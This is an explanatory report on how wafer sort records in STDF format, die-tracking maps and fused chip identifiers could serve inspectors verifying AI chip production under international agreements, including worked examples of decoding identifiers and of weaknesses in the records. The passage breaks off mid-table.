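# Wafer test records and fused chip identifiers as evidence of what a chip fab produced

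## How chips are made, tested and counted, and what an inspector would want to prove

Chip makers produce many copies of a chip at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. They run electrical tests on each chip while it is still part of the wafer, and the results are called wafer test records. Many makers also store a permanent number in each chip using fuses, which are tiny switches that can be set only once. This number, the electronic chip identifier (ECID), often encodes which wafer the chip came from and its position there. Companies use the test results to find problems in the manufacturing process and to decide which chips are good enough to sell. They use the identifier to trace chips that customers return.

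AI governance researchers care about chip production for a different reason. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and several proposed international agreements would limit or monitor who has them. Inspectors enforcing these agreements would need to know how many chips a factory, or fab, actually made and where those chips went. Test records and identifiers are an obvious source of evidence because the industry already produces them for individual chips, but inspectors would be relying on records written by the party they are inspecting.

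### From blank wafer to shipped chip

Production begins when a fab releases a lot, a batch of typically 25 blank wafers, each usually 300 mm across. The wafers travel together in a sealed box under one lot number, and a laser engraves each wafer's own number near its edge. On an advanced process, the lot then spends about three months going through more than a thousand steps, in which machines deposit thin layers, print patterns on them with light and etch the patterns into the material. The printing step, lithography, repeats one pattern across the wafer. Each complete copy is a die, and its position is a die site, whether or not the die there works. The fab's control software logs which machine handled which lot, when, and with what settings. A lot may finish with fewer wafers than it started with, such as 23 instead of 25, because a wafer broke or engineers took a few out for an experiment.

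Once the layers are complete, the fab runs a wafer acceptance test, which checks small test structures in the narrow lanes between the dies rather than the chips themselves. Probes touch these structures at a handful of places on each wafer and measure basic electrical properties, such as the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Foundries, the fabs that manufacture other companies' designs, commonly sell wafers on the basis of this test. If the measurements are within the limits, the foundry can deliver the wafer, and the customer carries the risk that many of its dies turn out faulty. A foundry can therefore account for every wafer without knowing how many working chips they held.

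Wafer sort, or probe test, examines the dies themselves. A card of fine needles touches a die's contacts, and a tester runs a program supplied by the chip's designer. The tester then assigns the die to a bin, a category such as a passing grade or a type of failure. The results for all the die sites on a wafer make up its wafer map. Some fabs do this work themselves, while others leave it to an OSAT, an outside company such as ASE or Amkor that packages and tests chips for their designer. If a chip has an ECID, the tester often writes it during wafer sort.

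A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies. A machine uses the wafer map to pick out the dies in passing bins and leaves the rest on the backing tape as scrap. This makes the output harder for an inspector to count, because 25 large discs have become hundreds of loose dies, some going to packaging and others to a scrap container. The cut also destroys the test structures in the lanes, so nobody can repeat the acceptance test.

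Packaging mounts the die on a base that brings in power and signals. For AI chips, this usually means placing the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared piece of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, does much of this work itself. Some products hold two large dies in one package, so the number of packages and the number of dies can differ. The example below assumes one large die per package.

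Final test repeats the electrical checks on the packaged chip, at operating speed and at more than one temperature, and determines its grade. Whether a chip "works" is partly a commercial decision. The die of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 144 processor blocks, but the company sells its main version with 132 enabled, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still be sold. The designer chooses the test limits, and a die that fails the limits for one product might pass looser limits for another.

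| Step | Record it leaves | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Lot start | Lot number, wafer numbers, product, date | Fab |
| Fabrication | Machine, time and settings for each step; wafers lost or split off | Fab |
| Wafer acceptance test | Measurements from a few places on each wafer | Fab, with a copy or summary for the designer |
| Wafer sort | Bin and measurements for each die; wafer map | Designer, and the fab or OSAT that ran the test |
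| Dicing and packaging | Dies picked, dies lost, packaging lot numbers | OSAT, or the fab if it does its own packaging |
| Final test | Bin and measurements for each packaged chip | Designer and OSAT |
| Shipment | Packing lists, invoices, customs papers | Designer, OSAT, carriers, customs authorities |

The companies that hold these records are often in different countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes most of the wafers in Taiwan. If inspectors had access only to the fab, they could get wafer counts and acceptance measurements but not the wafer maps they would need to count good dies. Where one company designs, fabricates and tests its own chips, as Intel does for many products, inspectors have fewer companies to visit, but that company could falsify every record consistently. When the firms are separate, a false wafer map at the OSAT has to match the designer's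 copy and the fab's wafer count to escape detection.

### Counting die sites

Suppose an invented AI chip measures 800 square millimetres. That is close to the largest die a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure, a field of 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. A common approximation for the number of complete dies on a round wafer is

N ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, as if no silicon went to waste. The second subtracts the partial dies around the rim. For a square die, √(2S) is the length of the diagonal, so the term amounts to the number of die diagonals that fit around the wafer's circumference.

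With d = 300 and S = 800, the first term is 70,686/800, or 88.4. The circumference is 942.5 mm and the diagonal is √1,600, or 40 mm, so the second term is 942.5/40, or 23.6. The difference is 64.8, which gives 64 complete dies. A lot of 25 wafers then has 1,600 die sites. If the fab declares 100 lots to the inspectors, it has declared 2,500 wafers and 160,000 die sites.

The formula is accurate enough for planning but too rough for an audit. Fabs cannot use the outermost few millimetres of a wafer, and excluding a 3 mm edge reduces the result from 64 dies to 61, a difference of 7,500 die sites over 2,500 wafers. An inspector would want the product's actual exposure layout, which shows exactly where the lithography machine prints each die. The layout normally stays the same from wafer to wafer, so once the inspector knows it, a wafer count gives a firm upper limit on the number of chips. The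 example continues to use 64 dies per wafer.

How far actual output falls below that ceiling depends on yield, the share of die sites that end as working chips. Yield is the product of the pass rates at wafer sort, in packaging and at final test. It varies from lot to lot and usually improves as a process matures, and companies guard the figure closely. In the example, one percentage point of yield equals 1,600 chips, so a fab that understated its yield by one point would conceal as many working chips as there are die sites in a whole lot.

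### What an inspector would want to prove

When a government has declared a fab and opened it to inspection, the inspectors know the building and the machines, but not whether the declarations cover everything the fab makes. The fab could produce undeclared chips by running wafers it never reports, or by reporting every wafer and passing off good dies as scrap. Its test records would be of little help in finding secret fabs. For those, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests using satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs, and carrying out challenge inspections of suspicious sites.

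How much hidden output matters depends on the agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) focus on AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt. At that scale, an inspector is looking for missing lots. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much stricter and would require every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a declared and monitored facility. If the example chip performed like an H100, one unreported wafer with half its dies working would supply 32 chips, twice the limit.

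The same draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to perform that many. One unreported lot at 50 percent yield has 800 working chips, which could reach the limit in about two weeks if they ran together without losses.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that fully inspecting the world's millions of AI chips at short intervals would be infeasible. For declared chips, inspectors can learn a lot from a sample. If 1 percent of the chips on a register were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But an undeclared chip is not on the register, so no sample drawn from it will find that chip, however large the sample. To detect undeclared chips, inspectors have to work from production records and account for all the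 die sites, or start from a chip that somebody has found.

This leaves the inspector with three separate questions. The first is whether the records match the declarations. If a fab declared 100 lots, there should be 100 lots' worth of fabrication logs, wafer maps, packaged chips and scrap. The second is where a particular chip came from, which matters when inspectors open a server or customs officers seize a shipment. The chip's ECID might trace to a lot and wafer that the fab declared, or to none. The third is whether the records and identifiers are genuine. A fab could keep a complete and consistent set of false records, and someone could write a legitimate chip's ECID into an undeclared one. In both cases the records would match the declarations and the chip would trace to a declared wafer, so the answers to the first two questions are only as reliable as the evidence that the data are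 genuine.

### What proposals for AI agreements ask of fabs

Proposals for AI agreements would require a good deal from fabs but contain little about test data. In an appendix, Baker describes how inspectors could verify accounts of AI chips using methods with precedents in nuclear arms control. He intends this to demonstrate feasibility, not to recommend a policy. He lists three measures against a fab under-reporting its output: instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, monitoring of the fab's purchases, and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves the site. The appendix does not mention test data.

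These measures would mainly constrain the number of wafers. An instrument on a machine can count the wafers going through, but it can't measure how many good dies they will yield. Watching the exits is also harder than it was for missiles. Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces let inspectors weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile. A lot of 25 finished wafers weighs a little over 3 kg without its box, so one person can carry it, and a busy fab constantly ships similar boxes of other products.

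*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes on-site inspections to establish how many chips a fab makes and of what kind. Inspectors might estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. They might also examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check that they contain any agreed control features. The paper does not discuss test data either. The estimate of maximum output would expose a fab whose declarations were far out of proportion to its equipment, but it would not reveal a few extra lots. If a fab can process, say, 20,000 wafers a month, the 2,500 declared wafers in the example use an eighth of one month's capacity, and another 100 could easily be hidden among the other products that fill the rest.

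Scher and Thiergart (2024) give a longer list of tools in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would have fabs register with a central verifier and allow inspectors, cameras and inventory audits, while firms along the supply chain documented each transfer and each period of storage. They think tracking new chips is comparatively manageable because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. They also want a unique identifier in every chip, and warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary. Their mechanisms for locating chips do not include wafer sort or final test records, but they do include a different kind of testing, in which inspectors check a few randomly chosen chips against the approved design. They leave the details of tracking production to future work.

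Baker and colleagues describe a chain of custody in which a verifier checks the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction. The verifier would rely on inspections, perhaps with video cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told them that many people in a company would learn of any change to an existing chip's design, because software enforces approvals and the company tests chips for anomalies. This gives some reassurance against a doctored design but none against an extra run of the approved one, since those wafers would use the same masks and pass the same tests.

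The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues does cover testing. Under Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until their installation in a declared facility, and production would stop wherever such monitoring was not in place. The article leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has yet written, so whether inspectors would see any test data is undecided. Article V requires a register of chips with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and lets the technical body demand custody records for transfers. It also treats a defective chip as a functioning one until the body has certified its destruction. Applied at the fab, that rule would make it much harder to pass off good dies as scrap, because each reject would have to be stored or certified as destroyed. But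 the annex would also define an AI chip, and that definition might not cover a bare die that failed wafer sort.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using a fab's own production records. Under its proposal, chip makers would report production volumes to a global registry, and inspectors would compare the entries with the fab's output logs, shipping and customs documents, and data from large buyers. To enforce production quotas, makers would also log each batch of wafers, with identifiers and other details, on a tamper-proof digital ledger. The proposal does not list test results among the records to compare, although "fab output logs" could be read to include them. The comparison with buyer and customs records is the stronger part of the proposal because those records come from outside the fab. The ledger would not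 stop a fab from leaving out a batch or entering a false count, because it only prevents entries from being altered later.

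## What wafer sort and final test records contain

Most test sites save their results in the Standard Test Data Format (STDF), which Teradyne, an American maker of test equipment, developed in 1985. SEMI, the trade association that publishes the chip industry's equipment standards, describes it as the most commonly used format in test and manufacture. An STDF file is a sequence of binary records that the tester writes as it works. Semiconductor Engineering explains that testers write binary because it is faster than writing text, and test time adds to the cost of the chip. A text version, ATDF, holds the same records.

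The 2007 revision, *Standard Test Data Format (STDF) V4*, mainly added records for faults inside a chip's logic, but it also reprints the older records that an inspector would use most, those that identify lots, wafers and dies.

### The file, record by record

Every record begins with four bytes that give its length and type. The first record identifies the STDF version and the kind of computer that wrote the file. Any audit-trail records come next, followed by a short record naming the 2007 revision. The master information record follows and describes the whole batch under test.

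The master record has 38 fields. They include the lot number, part type, test program name and revision, tester type and serial number, test facility, operator, temperature, and the time the tester started on the first part. A site can leave 30 of the fields blank, including the facility, the program revision and the tester's serial number. The other eight have no code for "missing": the setup and start times, station number, lot number, part type, program name, tester type, and the name of the computer that generated the data.

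One letter in the master record gives the test mode. P stands for production, D or E for development and engineering work, M for maintenance and Q for quality control. Engineering mode has ordinary uses, such as trying out a new test program, but the dies that pass in it are still part of the fab's output. If a fab declared only its production-mode files, the count would miss wafers tested in engineering mode, so inspectors would need the files from every mode.

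The test program matters as much as the results because its limits determine which dies count as good. The master record identifies the program only by name and revision, so an inspector would need a copy of that revision from the chip's designer to find out what a "fail" meant on a given day. The 2007 format also lets a tester log changes made to the test patterns on the machine and list any pins whose output the test ignored, but both features are optional. Another optional record can identify the prober (the machine that positions the wafer under the needles) and the probe card, so inspectors could check the results against the equipment on the test floor.

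At wafer sort, the data for each wafer sits between two records. The first contains the start time and the wafer identifier. The second contains the finish time and the number of parts tested, with optional counts of parts retested, aborted and passed. It can also hold the fab's own wafer number, in case the test floor uses a different one, and the number of the frame that holds the wafer during sawing. The frame number becomes important after sawing because the number engraved on the wafer is no longer readable.

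Within each wafer's records, a smaller pair of records marks the start and end of each die's data, with the measurements between them. A parametric record holds a number, such as a current, with its unit and limits, and a functional record holds a pass or fail. The closing part record gives the die's X and Y coordinates, the number of tests run, the test time in milliseconds and two bin numbers. The hardware bin is the broad category that determines how machines handle the die, while the software bin is finer and usually shows why the die failed. Since 2007, the part record can optionally include the ECID, which the tester adds after a colon at the end of a free-text description.

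Totals for the batch usually come at the end. They give the number of parts tested, the number in each bin and a summary of each test: how often it ran, how often parts failed it, the lowest and highest values, the sum of the values and the sum of their squares. The mean and variance can be calculated from these totals without the individual measurements. If n results have the sum S and their squares have the sum Q, the mean is S/n and the variance is Q/n − (S/n)². A final record gives the time the last part finished.

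### One wafer of the example chip

Suppose the example chip measures 25 by 32 mm and four dies meet at the exact centre of the wafer. With a 3 mm edge left unused, complete dies fit in eight rows of 4, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 8 and 4, which makes 64. (The approximation in the previous section gave 61 for the same edge.) This is an invented extract from the wafer sort file for wafer 7 of lot 42, with most of the records left out:

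| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Master information | Lot 42; part type X800; program X800_SORT, revision 3.1; tester T17; mode P; first part tested 2 March 2026, 08:14; facility blank |
| Wafer information | Wafer 7; first part tested 08:14 |
| Parametric test | Leakage current 3.1 A; upper limit 4.5 A |
| Part results | X 6, Y 1; hardware bin 1; test time 92,400 ms |
| Parametric test | Leakage current 5.2 A; upper limit 4.5 A |
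| Part results | X 8, Y 2; hardware bin 3; test time 11,900 ms |
| Part results | X 5, Y 4; hardware bin 4; test time 6,200 ms |
| Part results | X 5, Y 4; replaces earlier result; hardware bin 2; test time 93,000 ms |
| Wafer results | Wafer 7; last part tested 09:29; 64 parts tested; 1 retested; 40 good |

Bin 1 is for dies that pass at the full grade. Bin 2 dies pass with a few faulty blocks switched off. Dies in bin 3 leak more current than the limit allows, and those in bin 4 have faulty logic. To make a wafer map, software takes the latest result for each pair of coordinates and puts its bin number in a grid:

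```
 Y\X   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10
  1    .  .  .  4  2  1  4  .  .  .
  2    .  4  1  1  2  1  1  3  4  .
  3    4  1  2  1  1  1  4  1  1  3
  4    3  1  1  1  2  1  1  1  2  4
  5    4  2  1  1  1  3  1  1  1  2
  6    3  1  2  4  1  1  1  2  1  4
  7    .  4  2  3  4  2  3  2  4  .
  8    .  .  .  3  4  3  4  .  .  .
```

The map has 28 dies in bin 1, 12 in bin 2, 9 in bin 3 and 15 in bin 4. Another optional record gives the wafer's orientation and the direction of the axes. Without it, the bin totals stay the same, but the map could be upside down or mirrored, and a machine following it would then pick up the wrong dies.

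The wafer results record lists 40 good dies, but some of the other 24 may also be usable. The nine in bin 3 have working logic as far as the tests went, and some might run acceptably with better cooling or at a lower speed. If all 2,500 declared wafers resembled this one, bin 3 would hold 22,500 dies. An inspector would therefore want the count for every bin and the program that defines the bins, as well as the total that passed.

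### What weakens the file as evidence

The 2007 specification requires only five kinds of record: file attributes, revision name, master information, a part count and the closing master results. Wafer and part records are optional, and the required part count record allows a code for "missing" in place of the number of good parts. A valid file could therefore contain a lot number, a product, some times and equipment names, and a total of 1,600 parts tested, but no wafer data, coordinates or yield.

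A real test site would rarely work that way, since the machine that picks up the good dies needs a wafer map from somewhere. But missing records are among the most frequent faults in STDF data, according to Semiconductor Engineering. If an agreement only required fabs to hand over their STDF files, a fab could comply and give inspectors very little information, so the agreement would have to list the required records and fields.

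The fields that a site does fill in may be unreliable for innocent reasons. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Data Format Slows Chip Manufacturing Progress*, Keith Arnold of PDF Solutions, which sells software for analysing chip data, says that almost every customer uses the fields differently. Operators misspell entries typed by hand, and some files don't show whether the data came from Taiwan or Malaysia. When engineers have information that fits no field, they put it in a generic record as one long string. Text fields accept only basic Latin characters. NI's *Standard Test Data Format (STDF) Log (TSM)*, part of the manual for the company's test software, explains that the program replaces any others with question marks, so a lot or circuit board labelled in Chinese would lose its label. With so many ordinary errors, an inspector would find it hard to treat a blank or inconsistent field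 as a sign of cheating.

Retests are another ordinary practice that a cheat could use. Test floors repeat tests because a dirty needle or a poor contact can make a good die fail, as happened to the die at X 5, Y 4 in the example. STDF has a flag to mark a result as replacing an earlier one for the same part or the same coordinates. According to NI's *Retesting a DUT (TSM)*, updated in June 2026, when the prober sends coordinates that match an earlier die, NI's software discards the earlier bin result and leaves the part count unchanged. The file keeps the detailed records of both runs, but the wafer and bin totals include only the last run.

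Someone could pass off a good die as scrap by letting it pass, then testing it again with the needles not quite touching. The fail would replace the pass in the wafer map and the totals. Inspectors who received only maps and summaries would see an ordinary reject, but in the full file they would find a pass followed by a fail, which is much odder than a fail followed by a pass. The test synopsis would also reveal the retest, because NI's software counts every run there. If each die in the example starts with the same contact test, the synopsis shows 65 runs of it for 64 parts. To conceal the retest, the site would have to delete the first run's records and change the synopsis to match.

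STDF would do little to stop that. Its audit-trail record has only two fields, one for the time of a modification and one for the command that made it (noonchen 2022, *stdf_types.rs*, part of an open-source program for reading the files). Neither field identifies the person responsible or preserves the old values. The record is optional, and an editing program can change the file without adding one.

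The format has no field for a digital signature, a cryptographic hash or a checksum. The master record includes a "data protection code", but this is a single character whose meaning each user defines. Anyone who knows the published format can change a die's bin, recalculate the totals and save a file that is as valid as the original. A company can sign the finished file with separate software, but the signature will not reveal edits made before signing.

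The files carry no running number that would show if one were missing. If a site declared 100 lots but tested another and withheld its file, the files for the declared lots would still look complete. A lot's records can also be split across many files. In Semiconductor Engineering's *RITdb facilitates complex testing and enables new test floor analytics*, Ian Harrison of the test equipment maker Cohu says that some customers close the file every few devices to send the data sooner. They then have to join the pieces without losing any, and traceability suffers. To check that no files are missing, an inspector would need a list of them from a source other than the folder they are in, such as the tester's job history or the designer's copy.

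### What changes at final test

Final test also produces STDF files, but they have no wafer records, because the specification reserves those for wafer sort. The master record may show the package type and the test temperature. The X and Y fields in the part record normally contain −32,768, the code for a missing coordinate. The part record may include a serial number and an ECID, or only the part's place in the order of testing.

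In the example, if each of the 25 wafers in lot 42 had 40 good dies, 1,000 dies would go to packaging. Suppose 940 packaged chips later passed final test. Without an identifier linking the two sets of records, an inspector could check that 940 is a believable number, but not that the 940 chips contained dies from lot 42. The packaging company could have replaced some of them with dies from an undeclared wafer and kept the originals. With an ECID in both sets of records, the inspector could match each packaged chip to one die site and see which 60 dies did not end up in chips that passed.

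There can also be more part results than packages. A site that tests every chip both hot and cold may create two files, so 1,000 packages would have 2,000 part results. The test stage and temperature fields should distinguish the two runs, but both are free text, so one site might enter the temperature in Celsius, another in Fahrenheit, and a third might write "HOT".

### Tracking dies through assembly without an ECID

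Packaging companies can also connect the two tests by recording where each die goes. The industry standard for these records is SEMI E142, which SEMI approved in 2006. It defines a substrate map, a two-dimensional grid that represents whatever is carrying the parts and includes information about each position. PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142* lists wafers, frames, strips, trays, reels of tape, panels and circuit boards among the carriers it covers. A map can contain the layout, bin codes, device identifiers and transfer data, all in XML, a common text format for structured data.

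The connection begins when a machine moves a die off the wafer. Secrest's *Die Traceability* describes the sequence for packages built on strips, the metal frames that hold a row or grid of packages during assembly. The machine reads the wafer's identifier and downloads its map from the factory computer. It then places the good dies on a strip that has its own code, and a new map for the strip goes back to the computer.

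In *Thought Leader Article, Dave Huntley, PDF Solutions* (Knack, 2021), Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, who co-chaired the group behind E142, describes the reverse search, from a package back to the wafers its dies came from. The factory can find each die's wafer and original coordinates from the strip's identifier, the package's X and Y position on the strip, and a "layout path" showing the die's place inside the package. The layout path is needed when a package holds more than one die.

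For wafer 7, the record might show that the die at X 5, Y 4 went to row 3, column 2 of carrier C118. If the test machine takes the packages from C118 and logs which position each one came from, the final test result for row 3, column 2 belongs to that die. An AI chip would usually need a longer chain of records, with an entry for each move, because the die goes first onto the silicon it shares with the memory stacks and later onto the package base. If one of the machines recorded only the lot, the inspector could trace the chip to lot 42 but no further.

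These records would also make the scrap easier to examine. A die that leaves the wafer should have a transfer entry, and the rejects should still be on the tape. If the map showed 24 rejects for wafer 7 but inspectors found only 20 dies on the tape, the company would have to account for the other four. The inspectors would need every version of the wafer map, since companies update it as they go. Secrest gives the example of an inspection of solder balls, the small contacts on the die, which can turn a die that passed its electrical tests into a reject.

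The method works best inside the factory. Once a package leaves its tray or reel, its position no longer identifies it, so someone must already have linked that position to a mark on the package. Secrest points out that a circuit on the die avoids this problem because a tester can read it even after the chip is on a board. The packaging company also controls the database that holds the maps and could alter them, so the maps are most useful as a check when a different company ran wafer sort.

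Huntley told Knack that outside test and assembly houses were widely using the tracking data in 2021. His company sells software for this purpose. But in *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID*, he presents complete tracking as still to come and predicts that a wide range of products will eventually require it. Inspectors would have to find out which plants record individual transfers and which still follow whole lots.

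### Other formats and live data

Some companies don't use standard STDF. AMD, which designs AI chips, created its own format because its test data branches in ways that STDF can't represent, according to Arnold in Semiconductor Engineering. Others have developed their own variants. Inspectors could read these formats with the right documentation, but the company under inspection would have to supply much of it.

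SEMI closed its STDF working group in 2019 and turned to newer formats. Roos (2022) reports in *New Standards on Test Cell Data and Events* that SEMI's committee completed two standards that year, the first additions to tester data standards since the 2007 revision. The Rich Interactive Test Database (RITdb, or SEMI E183) stores results in an ordinary database and can also send them out during the test. Tester Event Messaging for Semiconductors (TEMS, or SEMI A4) only sends data out from the tester and the equipment around it.

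Both could get test results to an inspector sooner. A site normally sends an STDF file after testing has finished, so it could edit the file first. A live feed could deliver each result to an outside computer within moments. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Test Transparent With Better Data*, Laurent Bonneval of Teradyne, who chairs the TEMS group, describes a chip company using such a feed to count the devices at its OSAT without waiting for a report. Inspectors could do the same, although a tester running altered software could still send false results. Roos Instruments' *Data Infrastructure for Backend Smart Manufacturing* also advertises cryptographic signatures for RITdb data, a feature STDF lacks.

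The industry has been slow to adopt these standards. Soon after they came out, Bonneval counted three customers working with TEMS, and Ken Butler of Advantest, another large tester maker, knew of little commercial support outside Roos Instruments for anything except STDF. At the end of 2023, SEMI (2023) was still developing rules for using RITdb and describing proof-of-concept projects. A presentation by PDF Solutions' co-founder, Kibarian (2025), shows test sites sending STDF and CSV files (plain tables of values) through the company's data exchange network. NI's manual still described STDF logging in June 2026. Inspectors starting work now would mostly receive STDF files and would have to arrange live copies or signatures separately with each test site.

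## Identifiers fused into the chip: what they encode and how they are read

An STDF file links each test result to a lot, a wafer and a die site, but a chip in a server has no STDF file attached. The ECID can restore the link because it is an identifying number fused into the chip.

### How the number gets into the chip

Lithography repeats the same pattern across the wafer, so it can't practically give each die a different number. Chip makers instead print a row of blank one-time-programmable cells on every die and write the number into them later. Each cell stores one bit.

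One common type of cell is a fuse, a thin strip of metal or silicon that conducts until a tester forces a large current through it. The current pushes the strip's atoms along (electromigration), which permanently raises the strip's resistance. Wikipedia's *Fuse bit* credits IBM with inventing this kind of fuse in 2004. An antifuse insulates until a high voltage breaks through its insulating layer, and that spot then conducts permanently.

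Some fuses are large enough to read by eye. Fucili's 2019 patent application, *Die Identification by Optically Reading Selectively Blowable Fuse Elements*, describes fuses that a tester programs during wafer sort and that remain visible to optical inspection. Inspectors could use them to identify rejected dies, which may be too faulty to respond to a tester. By contrast, in Law's *Sidense and Intellitech collaborate on electronic chip IDs*, the memory designer Sidense promotes cells with no physically detectable state, because the same memory may also hold secret keys.

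Each cell can change in only one direction. If a blank cell reads 0 and a programmed one reads 1, wafer 7 is 000111 in binary. Someone who could still program the cells could change this to 001111, wafer 15, but not to 000110, wafer 6, because that would require restoring a blown fuse. Locking the cells prevents the change to wafer 15 as well. In the design that Law describes, the tester can write the identifier during wafer sort and then lock those cells against further programming, while leaving them readable in the field.

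The test program usually assembles the ECID from information the test floor already has. The lot number comes from the factory computer or an operator, the wafer number from the engraving near the wafer's edge, and the coordinates from the prober. The STDF file gets this information from the same sources, so it should agree with the ECID. But their agreement is weak evidence that either is true, because a false lot number given to the tester would go into both.

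Inspectors would want the program to write the number before it determines whether a die passes, because most rejects would then have one too. A die that the fab reported as scrap could then be traced to its wafer and site if it turned up in a server. If the program writes the number only after a die has passed, rejects stay blank. The design in Law can also store the die's speed grade, temperature grade and pass/fail status. A stored "pass" on a die that the wafer map lists as a reject would be good evidence that someone had falsified the map.

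### Reading the number back

Test equipment can read an ECID through the chip's test access port, a small set of contacts often called JTAG. The engineering association IEEE defines the port in its standard 1149.1, and IEEE (2013) added an instruction for reading ECIDs.

According to IEEE's working group, the equipment sends an instruction code into the chip one bit at a time. The chip then makes the matching circuit available, and the equipment shifts the data out, also one bit at a time. An older instruction, IDCODE, returns the manufacturer, part number and version, which are the same for every copy of a design. The 2013 instruction, ECIDCODE, returns the individual chip's number. Reading 64 bits takes 64 test clock cycles, or a few microseconds.

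ECIDCODE is optional, and the chapter on the ECID register (the small store from which the equipment reads the number) is one page long in a standard of more than 400 pages. The standard also provides languages for naming a register's fields and scripting the steps to read it. A maker could give inspectors descriptions written in these languages along with the chips. Without them, inspectors who reach the port may get only a string of bits.

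Inspectors may not be able to reach the port. A server board may have no connector for it, and makers often restrict the port on finished products because it also gives access to the chip's internal workings. Software is more convenient for reading thousands of chips. On some of Microchip's microcontrollers, for example, a program running on the chip can read a serial number made up of the lot, wafer and coordinates, but according to Microchip's *Signature Row* it can't write or erase the number. However, the answer passes through software that the chip's owner controls and could alter, so inspectors would have to run their own software or get a signed statement from the chip.

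### Decoding a 64-bit identifier

The Tegra, an Nvidia processor for tablets and other small devices, has one of the best-documented identifiers. The code for reading it is in U-Boot, an open-source program that starts a device before its operating system loads. The file *arch/arm/mach-tegra/fuse.c* (Ryhel, 2022) sets out the identifier's 64-bit layout and carries an Nvidia copyright notice from 2012–2013.

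Suppose the example chip used this layout, and consider the die at X 5, Y 4 on wafer 7 of lot 42. Suppose also that the fab's full code for lot 42 is K0042. Software would normally display the identifier as 16 hexadecimal characters, each representing four bits:

`61320094921C0A04`

| Field | Bits | Possible values | Bits in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | 4 | 16 | 0110 | 6 |
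| Vendor | 4 | 16 | 0001 | 1 |
| Fab | 6 | 64 | 001100 | 12 |
| Lot | 26 | 67,108,864 | 10000000001001010010010010 | 33,592,466, or K0042 |
| Wafer | 6 | 64 | 000111 | 7 |
| X | 9 | 512 | 000000101 | 5 |
| Y | 9 | 512 | 000000100 | 4 |

Some fields begin or end partway through a hexadecimal character. The fab number takes up the third character and the first half of the fourth, and the lot number starts in the second half. To decode the identifier, an inspector has to write out all 64 bits and split them at the field boundaries in the table.

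The lot code needs another step. It has five characters in base 36, which normally uses the digits 0 to 9 and then the letters A to Z for the values 10 to 35. The fuses store each character separately in six bits, which makes 30 bits. The boot code saves four of these by turning the whole lot code into a single number. It starts from zero and, for each character, multiplies the total by 36 and adds the character's value. K is 20, so K0042 becomes

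20 × 36⁴ + 0 × 36³ + 0 × 36² + 4 × 36 + 2 = 33,592,466.

A five-character lot code has 36⁵, or 60,466,176, possible values. Storing it takes 26 bits, which can hold 67,108,864 values, because 25 bits can hold only 33,554,432. To recover the code, the inspector repeatedly divides the stored number by 36 and notes the remainders. For 33,592,466, the remainders are 2, 4, 0, 0 and 20. Read in reverse, with 20 written as K, they give K0042.

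An inspector who guessed the layout could get a believable wrong answer. The last six characters of the example, 1C0A04, look like three bytes with the values 28, 10 and 4. Reading them as wafer 28, X 10, Y 4 would raise suspicion, since the lot has only 25 wafers. But for a die at the same position on wafer 3, the identifier would end in 0C0A04, and the guess would give wafer 12, X 10, Y 4, which is a real die site on a real wafer. On the map of wafer 7 shown earlier, the die at X 10, Y 4 is a reject with faulty logic. If wafer 12 had a similar map, the inspector would wrongly accuse the fab of selling a scrapped die.

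The published layout doesn't include everything an inspector would need. The file doesn't list which company has vendor code 1 or which plant has fab code 12. It gives the address of a second lot register that the code never reads, so the chip may hold more information about its lot than the 64-bit number. The X and Y fields can't hold negative numbers, although STDF coordinates can be negative. If a fab numbered its dies outwards from the centre of the wafer, it would have to add an offset to the coordinates before writing them to the fuses, and inspectors would have to know that offset to find the right test result.

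The software can also be wrong. The fuses that the code reads don't include the chip type, so the code sets it according to the model: 0 for the Tegra30, 1 for the Tegra114 and 3 for the Tegra124. For the Tegra210 it sets the type to 5, but Ryhel's file lacks the command that should end that step, so the program continues into the instructions for unknown chips and returns zero. Inspectors who used this version to survey a thousand Tegra210 chips would get the same identifier for every chip, even though nobody had copied anything.

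### When a chip doesn't match its documentation

STMicroelectronics (ST), a European chip maker, uses a 96-bit identifier in its STM32 microcontrollers, small processors that run appliances and industrial equipment. According to ST's *How to obtain and use the STM32 96-bit UID* (2024), 32 bits hold the X and Y coordinates, 8 hold the wafer number and 56 hold seven characters of the lot number. The characters are in ASCII, a standard code for text, so the lot number is easier to read than the Tegra's. Unlike the Tegra layout, ST's has no separate field for the fab.

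The guide gives the coordinates as binary-coded decimal, or BCD, in which each group of four bits represents one decimal digit. A group should therefore never exceed 9. But a user of ST's support forum, rnaegeli (2016), in *STM32F303CB Unique Device ID*, had already posted readings from four chips that didn't fit this description:

| Chip | Wafer | Coordinates as read | As BCD | As ordinary binary numbers |
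|---|---|---|---|---|
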